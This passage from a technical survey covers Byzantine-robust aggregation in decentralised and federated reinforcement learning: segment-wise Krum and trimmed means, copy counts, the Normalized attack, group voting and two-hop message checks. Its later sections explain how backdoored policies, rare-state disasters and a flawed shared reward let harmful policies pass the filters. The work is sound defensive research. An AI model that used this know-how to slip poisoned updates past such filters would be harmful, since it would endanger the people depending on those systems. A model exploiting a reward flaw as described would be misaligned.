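A filter applied to the whole policy must tolerate a distance of about 13, and a compromised peer can put all of it into the 514 parameters that turn the network's internal signals into actions. A filter applied separately to the final layer tolerates only about 1.1 there, whereas splitting the policy into four equal segments only halves the distance available to the attacker. With layer-by-layer filtering, the peer can still shift all three layers to their limits at once, so the total possible shift remains about 13, but the peer can no longer concentrate that shift in a layer of its choice.

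### How many copies are enough

An agent that collects one copy of a segment from a neighbour can compare it only with its own version. If the two differ, the neighbour may have learned something useful or may be compromised.

If at most f neighbours are compromised and the agent collects 2f + 1 copies of a segment, each from a different neighbour, at least f + 1 of the copies are honest. Because these are a majority, the median of each parameter lies within the range of the honest values, whatever the compromised neighbours send. The agent can use its own segment as one of the copies and collect only 2f from neighbours. Krum's guarantee needs 2f + 3 copies in total.

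For f = 1 this means three copies. An agent in the system of Yu and colleagues already collects three by default, one for each reference policy, but never compares them. To make the comparison reliable, it would also have to change how it picks senders, because the same neighbour may supply the same segment to two of the three policies, although the senders within each policy all differ. With one compromised neighbour out of eight, that neighbour supplies most copies of a given segment in 4.3% of rounds, and most copies of at least one of the four segments in 17% of rounds. The agent can reduce both figures to zero without extra traffic by never asking the same neighbour twice for the same segment in one round.

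Bandwidth grows in proportion to the number of copies. Guarding against four compromised neighbours takes nine copies. For the driving policy, that means about 2.5 megabytes per agent per round, which is manageable, but nine copies of the BERT-Large update that Hu and colleagues cite would come to 12 gigabytes.

An agent might hope to get by with fewer copies by picking neighbours at random. Suppose 4 of its 20 neighbours are compromised and it takes five copies. The number of ways to draw three or four bad neighbours is

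C(4,3) × C(16,2) + C(4,4) × C(16,1) = 480 + 16 = 496

out of C(20,5) = 15,504 possible draws, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The segment has a bad majority 3.2% of the time. If the agent draws new neighbours independently for each of ten segments, at least one segment has a bad majority with probability 1 − 0.968¹⁰, or about 28%.

| Copies per segment | Bad majority in one segment | Bad majority in at least one of ten |
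|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 89% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 60% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 28% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 7% |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

These risks are for a single round. Over 100 rounds, even an agent that takes seven copies will almost certainly receive a majority from attackers for at least one segment, and the attackers can then set that segment's median to any value. In a neighbourhood of this size, the agent should collect all nine copies.

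A peer could also draw five neighbours once per round and take all ten segments from them. The risk of any bad majority is then only 3.2%, but a bad majority affects the whole policy. The average number of captured segments per round is 0.32 whether the peer draws once or separately for each segment. Drawing once is better if a single captured segment is enough to ruin a policy, because captures happen in fewer rounds. If the attackers care only about the segment with the final layer, the two methods are equally risky.

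Random sampling works much better when an agent can choose from a large network. El Mrini and colleagues, whose agents request whole models from random peers, calculate the risk across all honest agents and all rounds. In one of their settings, 10 of 100 agents are compromised and each agent requests 15 models per round for 200 rounds. They plan for at most 7 bad models among the 16 an agent holds, including its own. Counting the possible draws exactly gives a 2.6% chance that at least one honest agent receives more than seven bad models in any round.

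If the same agents sampled independently for each of ten segments, there would be ten times as many draws, and the risk would rise to 23%. Collecting 17 copies of every segment instead of 15 would bring it back down to 2.3%. This agrees with the theorem of El Mrini and colleagues, in which the required number of copies grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws. The theorem's formula is too cautious to use directly, because for 99% confidence in this setting it gives a sample size of 476 when there are only 100 peers. El Mrini and colleagues therefore recommend trying different sample sizes, calculating the likely worst case for each from the exact distribution, and choosing the smallest size that keeps bad models in the minority.

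### FragKrum and copies without senders

All these calculations assume that the agent knows who sent each copy. *UnlinkableDFL* (Feng, Grübl and colleagues, 2026) removes that information to protect privacy. It cuts each model into encrypted packets and passes them through several other peers, so that an observer can't tell who sent what. The receiver pools the segments without sender labels. For each position in the model, it can then either average the available copies or apply FragKrum, which runs Krum on the copies of that one segment.

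The guarantee of FragKrum needs more than 2B + 2 copies of a segment, where B is the largest number of bad copies. The distance from the chosen copy to the nearest honest one is then at most

√[(n − B − 2)/(n − 2B − 2)] × δ

where n is the number of copies and δ the largest distance between any two honest ones. With 20 copies and B = 4 the factor is 1.2, and with B = 8 it is 2.2. At B = 9 the condition fails.

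Feng and colleagues tested this with 20 nodes in a full mesh, where every node receives segments from all the others. They trained small image classifiers for ten rounds and raised the number of compromised nodes from 0 to 10. In one attack, the compromised nodes trained on false labels. In the other, they added noise ten times as large as the normal variation of honest updates. Averaging lost accuracy under the false labels and collapsed under the noise. FragKrum stayed close to the clean run's accuracy up to the theoretical limit of eight compromised nodes, and often beyond it, but failed when ten nodes trained on false labels.

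The experiment shows that Krum can work on segments, but the attacks were easy to defend against. The noise was large enough to be conspicuous, and no attacker tried to hide within the normal variation among honest copies. The nodes also had fairly similar data, which keeps honest copies close together. Attackers made up 40% of the nodes (eight out of 20), more than the one third beyond which no method can guarantee progress in a complete network. But attackers who exploit that limit send different values to different neighbours, and in this experiment every node saw the same corrupted values.

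The missing labels also create a problem the test did not cover. B limits the number of bad copies, but one peer may be able to send many. The receiver deletes exact duplicates, so an attacker would alter each copy slightly. Once there are as many of these copies as honest ones, Krum will tend to choose one of them, because they lie so close together. Feng and colleagues leave flooding outside their threat model. A receiver that relies on 2f + 1 copies from different peers needs a way to limit each peer to one copy, even if it never learns which peer sent which copy.

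Their privacy tests suggest that a receiver could partly recover the missing labels. When the nodes' data differed widely and each node sent all its segments, a curious receiver could match segments to the right sender at least 95% of the time by comparing their contents. The figure fell to about 44% when the data was more similar. A defender could use the same method to group suspicious segments by sender, but an attacker can disguise its segments, and honest nodes would lose the privacy the system was built to give them.

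Sending fewer segments also weakens the filter. If each of 20 nodes sent only a tenth of its segments per round, a receiver would hold about three copies of each segment, including its own, which is too few for FragKrum's condition to allow even one bad copy. In a test without attackers, sending a tenth of the segments instead of all of them lowered accuracy on digits only from 92.9% to 91.0%.

### When each group supplies its own segment

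*FedBGS* (Turazza, Pietri and colleagues, 2026) applies the trimmed mean to segments. It first groups peers by how similar their data are. It then divides the last layer of the model into equal segments, and each group trains one. From time to time, the system picks a random peer as leader, which computes the trimmed mean of the updates for each segment and reassembles the model.

Only the members of a group supply copies of that group's segment, so every group needs its own honest majority. Suppose 20 peers are split into four groups of five, and three are compromised. These three make up only 15% of the network, but they would have a majority in a group that contained all of them. If the groups were formed at random, all three would end up in the same group 3.5% of the time. FedBGS, however, groups peers by the label frequencies they report for their own data, so compromised peers could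 probably get into the same group by reporting the same frequencies.

The leader is another weak point. If 3 of 20 peers are compromised, a randomly chosen leader is compromised 15% of the time, and a dishonest leader could skip the trimmed mean. FedBGS records a fingerprint of every update and of the final model on a blockchain, which shows that nobody altered them afterwards. The fingerprints don't show that the leader computed the model correctly, but other peers could check this by repeating the calculation from the stored updates. Turazza and colleagues measured how well FedBGS learns from unevenly distributed data, but they ran no attacks and assessed its security only in theory.

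### Faster mixing and a wider honest spread

Segments also affect how quickly information spreads. In Mosaic Learning, the method of Biswas and colleagues, each agent sends every segment to its own set of neighbours. Instead of sending its whole model to three neighbours, an agent can send each of three segments to three different neighbours, reaching nine agents with the same traffic. A compromised peer also benefits, reaching nine agents in the first round instead of three, with a third of the parameters for each.

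Biswas and colleagues studied how segmentation affects mixing speed without any attackers. In a simplified model where all agents minimise the same quadratic function, cutting the parameters into more segments made the agents agree faster. With neural networks trained on colour images, more segments instead slightly increased the distance between the agents' parameters, although their accuracies became more alike. The increase in distance was much larger when each agent had only two neighbours. The number of segments did not affect the accuracy of the average of all the agents' models, and segmentation made little difference to accuracy when all agents had similar data.

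Because of the wider spread, distance-based filters have to tolerate larger deviations from compromised peers too. A clipping radius set from runs with whole models may clip honest segments, and a rule like CS+ that adapts its radius will let attackers deviate further. The radius should therefore come from runs with the same segmentation as the final system.

The number of copies an agent gets also depends on whether it requests segments or receives them unasked. In Mosaic Learning the sender decides where its segments go, so an agent may hold three copies of one segment and only one of another. If every agent in a large network sends each segment to three others at random, a receiver gets fewer than three copies of a given segment about 42% of the time, and fewer than three is too few for a majority against one compromised peer. A compromised peer can also ignore the rule and send its segment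 to everyone. An agent that requests its copies, as in the method of El Mrini and colleagues, controls how many it gets and from whom.

### Whether the segments fit together

Segments from honest peers can also make a bad policy if they don't fit together. For example, suppose a simple driving network has two hidden units. In policy A, the first unit responds to a car close ahead and the second to a clear road, and the output layer brakes on the first signal and accelerates on the second. Policy B behaves identically, but its two units are swapped. A policy with the first layer of A and the output layer of B accelerates towards the car ahead and brakes on a clear road. Cutting inside the first layer can also fail, because if the first unit comes from A and the second from B, both respond to a car ahead and neither to a clear road.

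This is most likely to happen when agents train separately from different random starting points. Agents that start from the same parameters and mix often are less likely to use the same unit for different tasks. A few results suggest that segments from such agents fit together reasonably well. In the FragKrum test, the receiver chose each segment separately, so its new model could combine segments from several nodes, but accuracy stayed close to that of the clean run. The nodes replaced their models with the combined result after every round, which kept the models similar.

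For reinforcement learning, the only evidence comes from Yu and colleagues' simulated highway. Agents accepted 40% of reference policies that came whole from one neighbour, 49% of those made from two segments, 45% of those made from four and 46% of those made from six. If segments from different cars had usually been incompatible, the assembled policies should have failed the test more often than the whole ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that mixing adds useful randomness, similar to exploration. Acceptance also did not fall when the cars exchanged segments less often. With four segments, it was between 45% and 52% when they mixed after every 8 policy updates, and about 58% when they waited for 72 or 144 updates. But the test is so noisy that acceptance rates prove little. Running the assembled policies and measuring their return would give much better evidence.

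Yu and colleagues mention cutting the model by layer, by functional module or by size, and chose equal sizes for simplicity. Equal sizes balance the load on the network, but the cuts fall in arbitrary places. In the driving policy with 68,098 parameters, stored layer by layer and unit by unit, the first of the three cuts splits the incoming weights of the 60th unit in the second hidden layer down the middle. That unit then gets half its incoming weights from one neighbour and half from another.

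Cutting by layer keeps each unit's incoming weights together and lets a filter apply a separate standard to the small final layer. It doesn't prevent the mismatch between policies A and B, which arises at the boundary between two layers. The segments are also very unequal in size, so whoever supplies the middle layer of the driving policy supplies 97% of its parameters. In a network with one hidden layer, an operator could instead keep each unit's incoming and outgoing weights in the same segment. Each unit would then affect the output as it did in its original policy, although the assembled policy might still duplicate some units and lack others.

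Before relying on any of these schemes, an operator can assemble policies from segments of honest agents' policies and compare their return with that of the original complete policies. If the assembled policies have a much lower return, the segments do not work well together. A robust rule cannot correct this, because it can happen even when every copy the rule compares is honest.

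## What tests on reinforcement-learning agents show

Most of the attack tests described so far used image classifiers, and Yu and colleagues tested selective mixing on simulated cars without attackers. A few researchers have attacked reinforcement-learning agents. In their experiments, robust rules often kept the team's reward near its normal level, but an attack designed to get past those rules defeated them. The strongest guarantees cover tampered links between honest agents, but not compromised agents.

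### Why results from image classifiers may not carry over

A reinforcement-learning agent collects its training data by acting, so an attack that damages its policy also damages the data. If an attack makes a car stop changing lanes, for example, the car no longer records what happens when it changes lanes, so its own experience can't correct the mistake. A classifier that learns from a fixed set of labelled images still has the same images after an attacker damages its parameters, and further training on them can repair some of the damage.

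Honest updates can also be very noisy. Several of the tests below use policy-gradient methods, which make each chosen action more probable in proportion to the return that followed. Suppose an invented task has a single step and two equally probable actions, worth 10 and 8. The policy has one parameter, and raising it makes the better action more probable. Each try of the better action contributes 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the update, and each try of the worse one contributes −0.5 × 8 = −4. The true average is 0.5, which favours the better action. But with a batch of 16, the update points the wrong way if the agent happens to try the better action seven times or fewer. This has a probability of 40%, so on average four out of ten honest agents would send an update in the wrong direction. A filter loose enough to accept all these honest updates would also accept a wide range of harmful ones from an attacker.

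Subtracting the average return, as in the advantage test in selective mixing, would remove the noise in this example. Some noise always remains in real tasks, but reducing it makes attackers easier to tell apart from honest agents. The two defences described next therefore combine a filter with noise reduction.

### From a trusted server to agreement among agents

Fan, Ma and colleagues introduced FedPG-BR in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2021). In federated reinforcement learning, each agent practises on its own copy of the same task and sends policy updates to a central server, which combines them into a shared policy. A compromised agent's actions do not affect the other agents' surroundings, so it can harm them only through the updates it sends.

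*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) describes FedPG-BR, in which a server computes a median of the received updates and averages those that lie close to it in direction and length. The server also runs the policy itself to compute its own update, and combines the two in a way that reduces noise. FedPG-BR resisted the advanced attacks that researchers had already developed for image classifiers. But it needs a server that everyone trusts, and its proof assumes a fixed upper limit on the noise in every gradient estimate, whereas ordinary policy-gradient theory limits only the variance.

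*Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues, 2024) removes both the server and the noise assumption. In its method, DecByzPG, every agent can send messages to every other. The agents use a shared random number generator to choose whether they all collect a large or a small batch of episodes. After a large batch, each agent computes a fresh update. After a small one, it corrects its previous update, which reduces noise for the same amount of data. The agents then exchange updates, and each combines those it receives using a robust rule and takes a learning step.

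A compromised agent can send different updates to different recipients, so honest agents may hold different policies after a single step. DecByzPG therefore ends each step with several rounds of exchange that bring the agents' parameters closer together. Each round at least halves the bound on the largest distance between the agents that the guarantee covers, so ten rounds reduce it to at most 1/1,024 of its starting value. Compromised agents can still shift the average during these rounds, but only by a constant times the starting distance, which low noise keeps small. The exchanges also add network traffic. With 13 agents, ten rounds take 13 × 12 × 10 = 1,560 messages per learning step, each as long as the whole policy.

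The guarantee of Jordan and colleagues concerns how many episodes each agent must collect before the gradient of its expected return has a typical length of at most ε. Ignoring constants, that number is

α^(3/2)/ε⁴ + α^(1/2)/(Kε⁴) + α^(1/2)/(K^(1/2)ε³) + 1/(Kε³)

where K is the number of agents and α, which must be below one quarter, is the compromised share. Without attackers, only the last term remains, so 13 agents each need a thirteenth of the episodes that one agent would need alone. With three of the 13 compromised and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 1,690, compared with 77 for 13 honest agents and 1,000 for a single agent. By this bound alone, an agent that wants high precision might do better by itself.

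A small gradient also shows only that small changes to the policy would not help much, so the policy may have settled at a poor solution. In large teams, the guarantee can leave out a few honest agents, although with three compromised agents out of 13 it covers all ten honest ones. The guarantee holds even if different agents are compromised in each step, but it assumes that attackers never corrupt the parameters an agent keeps from one step to the next, as malware might.

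Jordan and colleagues tested DecByzPG with three of 13 agents compromised on two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). The compromised agents acted at random, sent large noise, or chose updates that cancelled the honest average. Over ten runs per setting, DecByzPG learned almost as well under each attack as plain averaging did without one, and faster than a single honest agent. Random actions hardly affected plain averaging on Cart Pole but ruined it on Lunar Lander, so a defence may succeed on an easy task only because the attack does little harm there. None of the three attacks was designed to stay within the normal variation among honest updates.

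### An attack on the direction of learning

Fang and colleagues designed the Normalized attack to turn the combined update through the largest possible angle. Earlier attacks tried to move the update as far as possible from its honest value, but distance is a poor measure of harm. Suppose the honest update is (1, 0). An attack that changes it to (3, 0) moves it by 2, yet the policy still changes in the right direction, only in longer steps. An attack that changes it to (0, 1) moves it by only 1.41 but stops all progress in the useful direction.

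Like the attack in *A Little Is Enough*, this one keeps its updates within the range a filter must accept because honest updates are noisy. It changes the direction of the combined update slightly in every round. Reinforcement-learning problems usually have many poor solutions where training can settle, and repeated small changes can lead the policy to one of them. FedPG-BR remains vulnerable even though its server has its own experience, because it uses that experience to reduce noise, not to test whether the combined update would raise the reward.

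In the main experiments, nine of 30 agents were compromised, and the attacker knew every agent's update and the server's rule. Fang and colleagues used Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Inverted Pendulum, a pole-balancing task in which the agent chooses how hard to push. They measured the trained policy's average reward over ten episodes, which can be at most 500 on Cart Pole and 1,000 on Inverted Pendulum. The last column of the table shows their own defence, which trains five policies in separate groups.

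| Task and rule | Attack | Reward without attack | One shared policy, attacked | Five groups, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, FedPG-BR | Normalized | 500 | 101.4 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander, coordinate-wise median | Normalized | 219.3 | −33.3 | Similar to plain averaging without attack |
| Inverted Pendulum, trimmed mean | Random actions | 1,000 (with five groups) | 152.7 | 1,000 |

Of the attacks tested, only the Normalized attack seriously damaged FedPG-BR on all three tasks. It still worked, though less well, when the attacker knew only the compromised agents' updates; FedPG-BR then scored 242.6 on Cart Pole. When the agents received slightly different rewards for the same action, the attack brought FedPG-BR's score below 100. The attack also harmed the robust rules when it started halfway through training. The attacker needs to know which rule the server uses, but an operator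 should assume that the attacker can find out.

On Inverted Pendulum, the trimmed mean lost most of its reward to agents that acted at random, which are among the crudest attackers. Success against sophisticated attacks on images would not have revealed this weakness.

### Separate groups that vote on actions

Fang and colleagues' defence assigns each agent to one of several groups by a fixed calculation on its identifier. Each group trains its own policy with a robust rule and never mixes with the others. After training, an agent runs all the policies. If the actions are separate options, such as left and right, it takes the one most policies choose. If an action is a quantity, such as a force, it takes the geometric median of the proposed values.

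Voting avoids several problems of parameter filters. Policies that differ only in the order of their hidden units vote identically, even if their parameters are far apart. An attacker also gains nothing from sending extreme parameters if they affect only one vote.

Fang and colleagues also prove how many compromised agents a vote can withstand. In the worst case, each compromised agent controls a different group and switches that group's vote from the winning action to the runner-up. Each switch reduces the lead by two, so the action is safe if the number of compromised agents is less than half the lead. If the two actions tie, a fixed order decides. When five groups agree, the vote withstands two compromised agents. If the groups split three to two, one compromised agent may be enough to change the action.

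For quantities, the proof limits how far the result can move:

change ≤ 2w(K − f)/(K − 2f)

where K is the number of groups, f the number of compromised agents, which must be below K/2, and w the largest distance between any group's proposal and the combined action before the attack. With five groups and two compromised agents, the limit is 6w. If the honest proposals lie up to 0.1 from the combined force, the attackers can shift that force by as much as 0.6.

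The experiments far exceeded these limits, with nine compromised agents and only five groups. The robust rule inside each group probably explains the good results. A group of six loses its honest majority when three members are compromised, and attackers need three such groups to control the vote. If the nine attackers are assigned to groups at random, they get three such groups only 0.6% of the time. Plain averaging inside the groups, where one attacker is enough to capture a group, did not withstand the attacks even with voting.

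Fang and colleagues report that the defence also worked on Cart Pole with 40% of the agents compromised. With 12 attackers among 30 agents, at least three of the five groups would lack an honest majority in 34% of random assignments. The result may therefore depend on which agents shared a group, so the experiment should be repeated with different assignments. An attacker who can choose its identifiers before joining could also pick its groups, because the assignment is a fixed calculation.

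Several other features limit what the high scores mean for a team that gossips:

- Each group has a trusted central server. Without one, the members of a group would have to exchange updates only with one another, and in a sparse network they might have no links to do so.
- The vote begins after training. Until then, the agents in a captured group act on its harmful policy, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a road.
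- Each policy learns from only a fifth of the agents. This cost little reward on these small tasks, but harder tasks may need more experience per policy.
- The scores on Cart Pole and Inverted Pendulum have a ceiling. A policy that an attack has made less steady still gets full marks if the pole stays up.

Fang and colleagues tested only attacks that lower the reward in general. They leave backdoors and other targeted attacks to future work.

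### Sharing estimates of value

A separate line of research concerns agents that share their critics but not their policies. These agents act in a common environment and all see its full state, but each has a private reward. To estimate the average reward that the team will collect, they must combine what they learn. Figura and colleagues showed that one stubborn agent can take over this process and redirect the whole team.

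Temporal-difference learning adjusts a value estimate after every step. Suppose an agent values its current state at 5, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a state that it values at 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the new evidence suggests a value of 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 for the first state, so the agent raises its estimate by a fraction of the 1.4 difference. In the decentralised version, the agent also averages its estimate's parameters with those of its neighbours.

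Wu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, replaced this average with a trimmed mean that discards the q largest and q smallest values an agent receives for each parameter, but never its own. Existing proofs for supervised learning did not cover this method, because temporal-difference updates do not follow the gradient of any fixed function and each state depends on the one before. Wu and colleagues proved that the honest agents nevertheless come to agree, and that their estimates approach the attack-free result to within a squared error of the order of

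Dδ²/(1 − γλ)²

Here δ² measures how much the honest agents' rewards differ, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how far back each new reward affects earlier states. D measures how far the agents are from averaging over the whole team:

D = N/m − 1

where N is the number of honest agents and m is the smallest number of values, including its own, that any of them averages after trimming. The proof requires q to be at least the number of compromised neighbours and less than a third of the number of honest ones.

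With ten honest and two compromised agents in a complete network, each honest agent receives 11 values, discards four and averages eight including its own, so D = 0.25. If each honest agent has only four honest neighbours and one compromised neighbour, it averages four values and D = 1.5, which makes the error bound six times as large. Changing λ can have a larger effect. With γ = 0.9, raising it from 0 to 1 multiplies this part of the error by up to 100. Wu and colleagues recommend a small λ for sparse networks or very different rewards, although a larger λ normally gives a better estimate when all agents are honest. If all the honest agents have the same reward, δ is zero and this error disappears.

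Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks*, proved that no algorithm can always find the value of the honest agents' average reward if even one agent may be compromised. Their argument resembles Sundaram and Gharesifard's for private cost functions. Suppose four agents always receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one of them is compromised but follows the protocol. If it is the agent with reward 1, the correct average is (2 + 3 + 4)/3 = 3. If it is the agent with reward 4, the correct average is 2. The agents with rewards 2 and 3 see the same messages in both cases, so they must reach the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in at least one case.

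Hairi and colleagues then considered a weaker goal, finding some weighted average in which every honest reward counts, and proved that this is impossible too. If up to f agents may be compromised, no algorithm can guarantee that fewer than f honest agents have zero weight. In a team of ten with two compromised agents, the rewards of two of the eight honest ones may count for nothing. This could matter a great deal if, for example, only two vehicles in a fleet receive a penalty for driving too close to cyclists. The result holds even in a complete network, but not when the honest agents share a reward, because the proof relies on their rewards being different.

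Hairi and colleagues also proposed a trimmed-mean method. They proved that honest agents reach agreement, but only for value estimates with a single parameter, and agreement does not make the estimate accurate. Their simulation used 40 parameters, in a task where ten agents, two of them compromised, had to cover a set of landmarks. The trimmed mean performed best overall against three attacks. With Krum, the honest agents agreed closely on a poor estimate. Another rule accepts only parameters that point in roughly the same direction as the receiver's own. Under one attack, its estimates stayed fairly accurate but the agents did not reach agreement. Measuring only agreement or only accuracy would have missed one of these failures. The agents followed a fixed random policy, so the results do not show how much reward a team would lose if it learned from the estimates.

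### Checking messages through a second route

Like clipping, trimming can make a link one-sided, because agent A may keep B's value while B discards A's. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, avoid this by checking whether a message was altered in transit, regardless of how unusual its content is. Their agents exchange Q-values, the expected long-term costs of taking each action in each state. Each agent sends its Q-values to its neighbours, which pass them on to their own neighbours, so a receiver can compare copies that arrived by different routes.

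Suppose an attacker can tamper with F links in each of the two rounds. In the first round, each of these links can give a false value to the agents at both ends, so up to 2F agents pass on false copies. Tampering in the second round can create another F false copies. A receiver may therefore get 3F identical false copies, so it accepts a value only if at least 3F + 1 copies agree. To guarantee 3F + 1 true copies, two agents need 6F + 1 short routes (direct links or shared neighbours) between them.

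The network condition is that any two agents have either no short routes between them or at least 6F + 1, and that the well-connected pairs link the whole team. If this holds and the team keeps trying every action in every state, all agents' Q-values converge to the optimal ones with probability one. An operator can check the condition quickly even for a large network, whereas no fast general method is known for checking r-robustness.

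The condition is harder to meet than to check. Lee and Panagou suggest meeting it with a core of 6F + 1 agents, each linked to every other agent in the network. With ten agents and one tampered link per round (F = 1), the core has seven members and the network needs 42 of the 45 possible links, which cars with short-range radios could rarely maintain.

In a simulation with this network, ten robots learned which pair to assign to each of six tasks. In each round, an attacker replaced the values on one random link with 10,000. The robots found the best pair for all six tasks when they used the two-hop check, but chose a wrong pair for four of them when they used an earlier method based on trimming.

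*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) extends the check to agents that share critic and reward-model parameters and use them to improve their own policies. F is now the total number of tampered transmissions across both rounds. A core of r agents is enough if r > 2F, and a receiver accepts a message once r − F copies agree. With ten agents and F = 1, a core of three needs 24 of the 45 possible links. The critics and reward models then converge to the same values as without an attack, and each policy converges to a stable solution of the attack-free learning process.

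The proof assumes that critics and reward models are linear, but the experiment used small neural networks. Ten agents learned to form a circle around a landmark while an attacker altered the parameters sent over one or two links. Over five runs, the two-hop check matched the reward of an unattacked team, while the trimmed mean and a more elaborate method based on it ended with lower rewards. The two-hop check requires a lot of traffic, since each agent in a complete network of ten receives nine direct messages and up to 81 relayed copies.

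Both guarantees assume that every agent is honest and that only the links between agents are compromised. If an agent has learned from a faulty reward or carries a backdoor and sends the same parameters to everyone, all the copies agree and the receivers accept them. The check would expose some agents that send different values to different neighbours, but the proofs do not cover them. Lee and Panagou avoid the impossibility result of Hairi and colleagues only because they assume that no agent is compromised. Digital signatures, which let a receiver detect altered messages, address much of the same problem with fewer links, but they cannot replace a message that an attacker has blocked.

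The table compares the methods. Agents did not gossip whole policies over a sparse network in any of these tests, and none of the attackers planted a backdoor.

| Method | What agents share | What is compromised | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedPG-BR (2021) | Policy updates, through a server | A minority of agents | Convergence if gradient noise has a fixed limit |
| DecByzPG (2024) | Policy updates and parameters, all to all | Fewer than a quarter of agents | Nearly all honest agents reach a point where small changes help little |
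| Group voting (2025) | Policy updates within each group, through a server | At most two agents, if five groups agree fully; nine of 30 in tests | The same action as without an attack |
| Trimmed temporal-difference learning (2020) | Value estimates | Fewer than a third as many neighbours as there are honest ones | Limited error, larger in sparse networks and with differing rewards |
| Trimmed-mean method of Hairi and colleagues (2024) | Value estimates, all to all | Fewer than a third of agents | Agreement, for estimates with one parameter |
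| Two-hop Q-learning (2026) | Q-values | F links per round; all agents honest | Optimal Q-values |
| Two-hop actor-critic learning (2026) | Critics and reward models | F transmissions per step; all agents honest | The attack-free result, for linear models |

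## Finding harmful policies that pass the filters

Those tests left out backdoors, which exploit weaknesses in both kinds of filter. The advantage test gives little weight to rare states. Robust aggregation rules evaluate parameters by distance, but a dangerous policy's parameters can be close to those of a safe one.

The weaknesses of the advantage test set out below are deductions from the formula that Yu and colleagues published, not measurements.

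### A small gain and a rare disaster

Suppose a reference policy gains 0.2 over the agent's own policy in ordinary states but loses 100 in one of every thousand states that the agent visits. Its average gain is

0.999 × 0.2 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.0998

or about 0.1, so even an agent that knew the exact average would accept the policy. A loss of 100 is about the worst possible in the soft actor-critic simulations. The reward there is at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so a car can expect at most 100 in future reward, and a crash costs it everything it could still have earned.

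A sample of 50 states misses the dangerous state with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or 95%. If the state turns up once, the estimate falls to −1.8 and the agent rejects the policy. Larger samples help only up to a point. Ignoring other sources of noise, the agent rejects the policy 5% of the time with 50 samples, 39% with 500, 26% with 1,000 and 0.3% with 10,000, because the estimate from a very large sample approaches the true average, which is positive. An agent that also checked the worst single result among 10,000 samples would almost certainly find the dangerous state.

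A backdoor is harder to find because its trigger may never occur in the agent's own experience. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) defines a backdoored policy as one that acts exactly like the best policy in every state the best policy visits, and differs only in other states. If an agent visits only the states the best policy visits, the weight d(s) is zero wherever the two policies differ, so they have the same advantage however large the sample.

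Triggers can take forms other than a sticker. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) distinguishes artificial triggers, which the attacker adds, from semantic ones, which could include a rare but natural situation such as a flooded road. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) also describes triggers that are sequences, such as four particular actions in a row. A policy with memory could respond to such a sequence, but the advantage test would almost never present the actions in the right order, because it draws single moments at random from the agent's records.

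### Randomness, untried actions and a flawed reward

The entropy bonus can hide a small loss of value, and it can be larger when actions are quantities. If a car draws its acceleration from a bell curve, widening the curve by a factor of 2.7 raises the entropy by 1. At a temperature α of 0.2, this adds a bonus of 0.2 per state, so a policy that loses 0.15 in value per state still has an advantage of 0.05 and passes. Yu and colleagues' agents adjust α automatically, lowering it when their policies become more random than a set target, so this weakness should shrink as the harm builds up. Leaving the entropy term out of the test would remove the weakness.

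The test also depends on the critic, which learns from the actions its agent has taken. Suppose in some state braking is worth 10, coasting is worth 8, and accelerating hard is worth 0 because it causes a crash. The agent brakes half the time and coasts half the time, so its policy is worth 9. It has never accelerated hard there. A reference policy that brakes half the time and accelerates hard otherwise is worth 5. But if the critic wrongly values hard acceleration at 12, an agent that averages the critic's values over all actions, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities, and subtracts the value of its own policy gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 − 9 = 2 and accepts the reference policy.

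The published estimate uses only recorded actions, so the critic's wrong guess doesn't affect it. Leaving an action out values it at zero, which happens to be right for a crash, and the estimate is −4. Subtracting the value of the state first makes the test much less noisy but removes this accidental protection. The missing action then counts as if it were worth 9, the same as the current policy, and the estimate becomes +0.5. An agent can check for this by averaging π̃(a|s)/π_rec(a|s) over its samples. The average should be close to one if the reference policy keeps to recorded actions. Here it is 0.5, because half of the policy's probability falls on an action missing from the records.

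Even a perfect critic cannot correct a flawed reward. In the "Merge" simulation the reward is the average speed of all vehicles, and a collision costs nothing beyond the end of the run. Vehicles using RSM scored about 0.66 per step, which at γ = 0.99 is worth 66 in total. A policy that raised the score to 0.68 would gain 0.02 per step. If the critic counts no reward after a crash, that gain outweighs a crash probability of up to

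0.02 / (0.99 × 66) ≈ 0.03% per step

which adds up to about 20% over a run of 750 steps, or 75 seconds. The agent would therefore accept a slightly faster policy that crashed in almost one run in five.

Selective mixing protects an agent from a neighbour that has learned from a different reward, but not from a flaw in the reward they all share. Every neighbour would accept the faster policy too, so checking with them would not help. This harm doesn't require an attacker. One car may learn to exploit the flaw by accident, and the others will copy its policy because it scores well.

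### Why distance is a poor measure of harm

Raynal and Troncoso (2024) argue in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* that no filter can reliably separate good updates from bad ones while still letting its user learn much. They divide most existing filters into distance-based ones, such as Krum and clipping, and behaviour-based ones, which test how a received model performs.

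Raynal and Troncoso frame their argument as two games. In the first, a participant receives an update that is either harmless or harmful and must use its filter and its own data to tell which. In the second, it must use only its own data to build a model whose error is within ε of the best possible. They compare how well the participant does in the second game with its own data and with everyone's data combined. The difference is its learning potential, which measures how much it could gain from the others.

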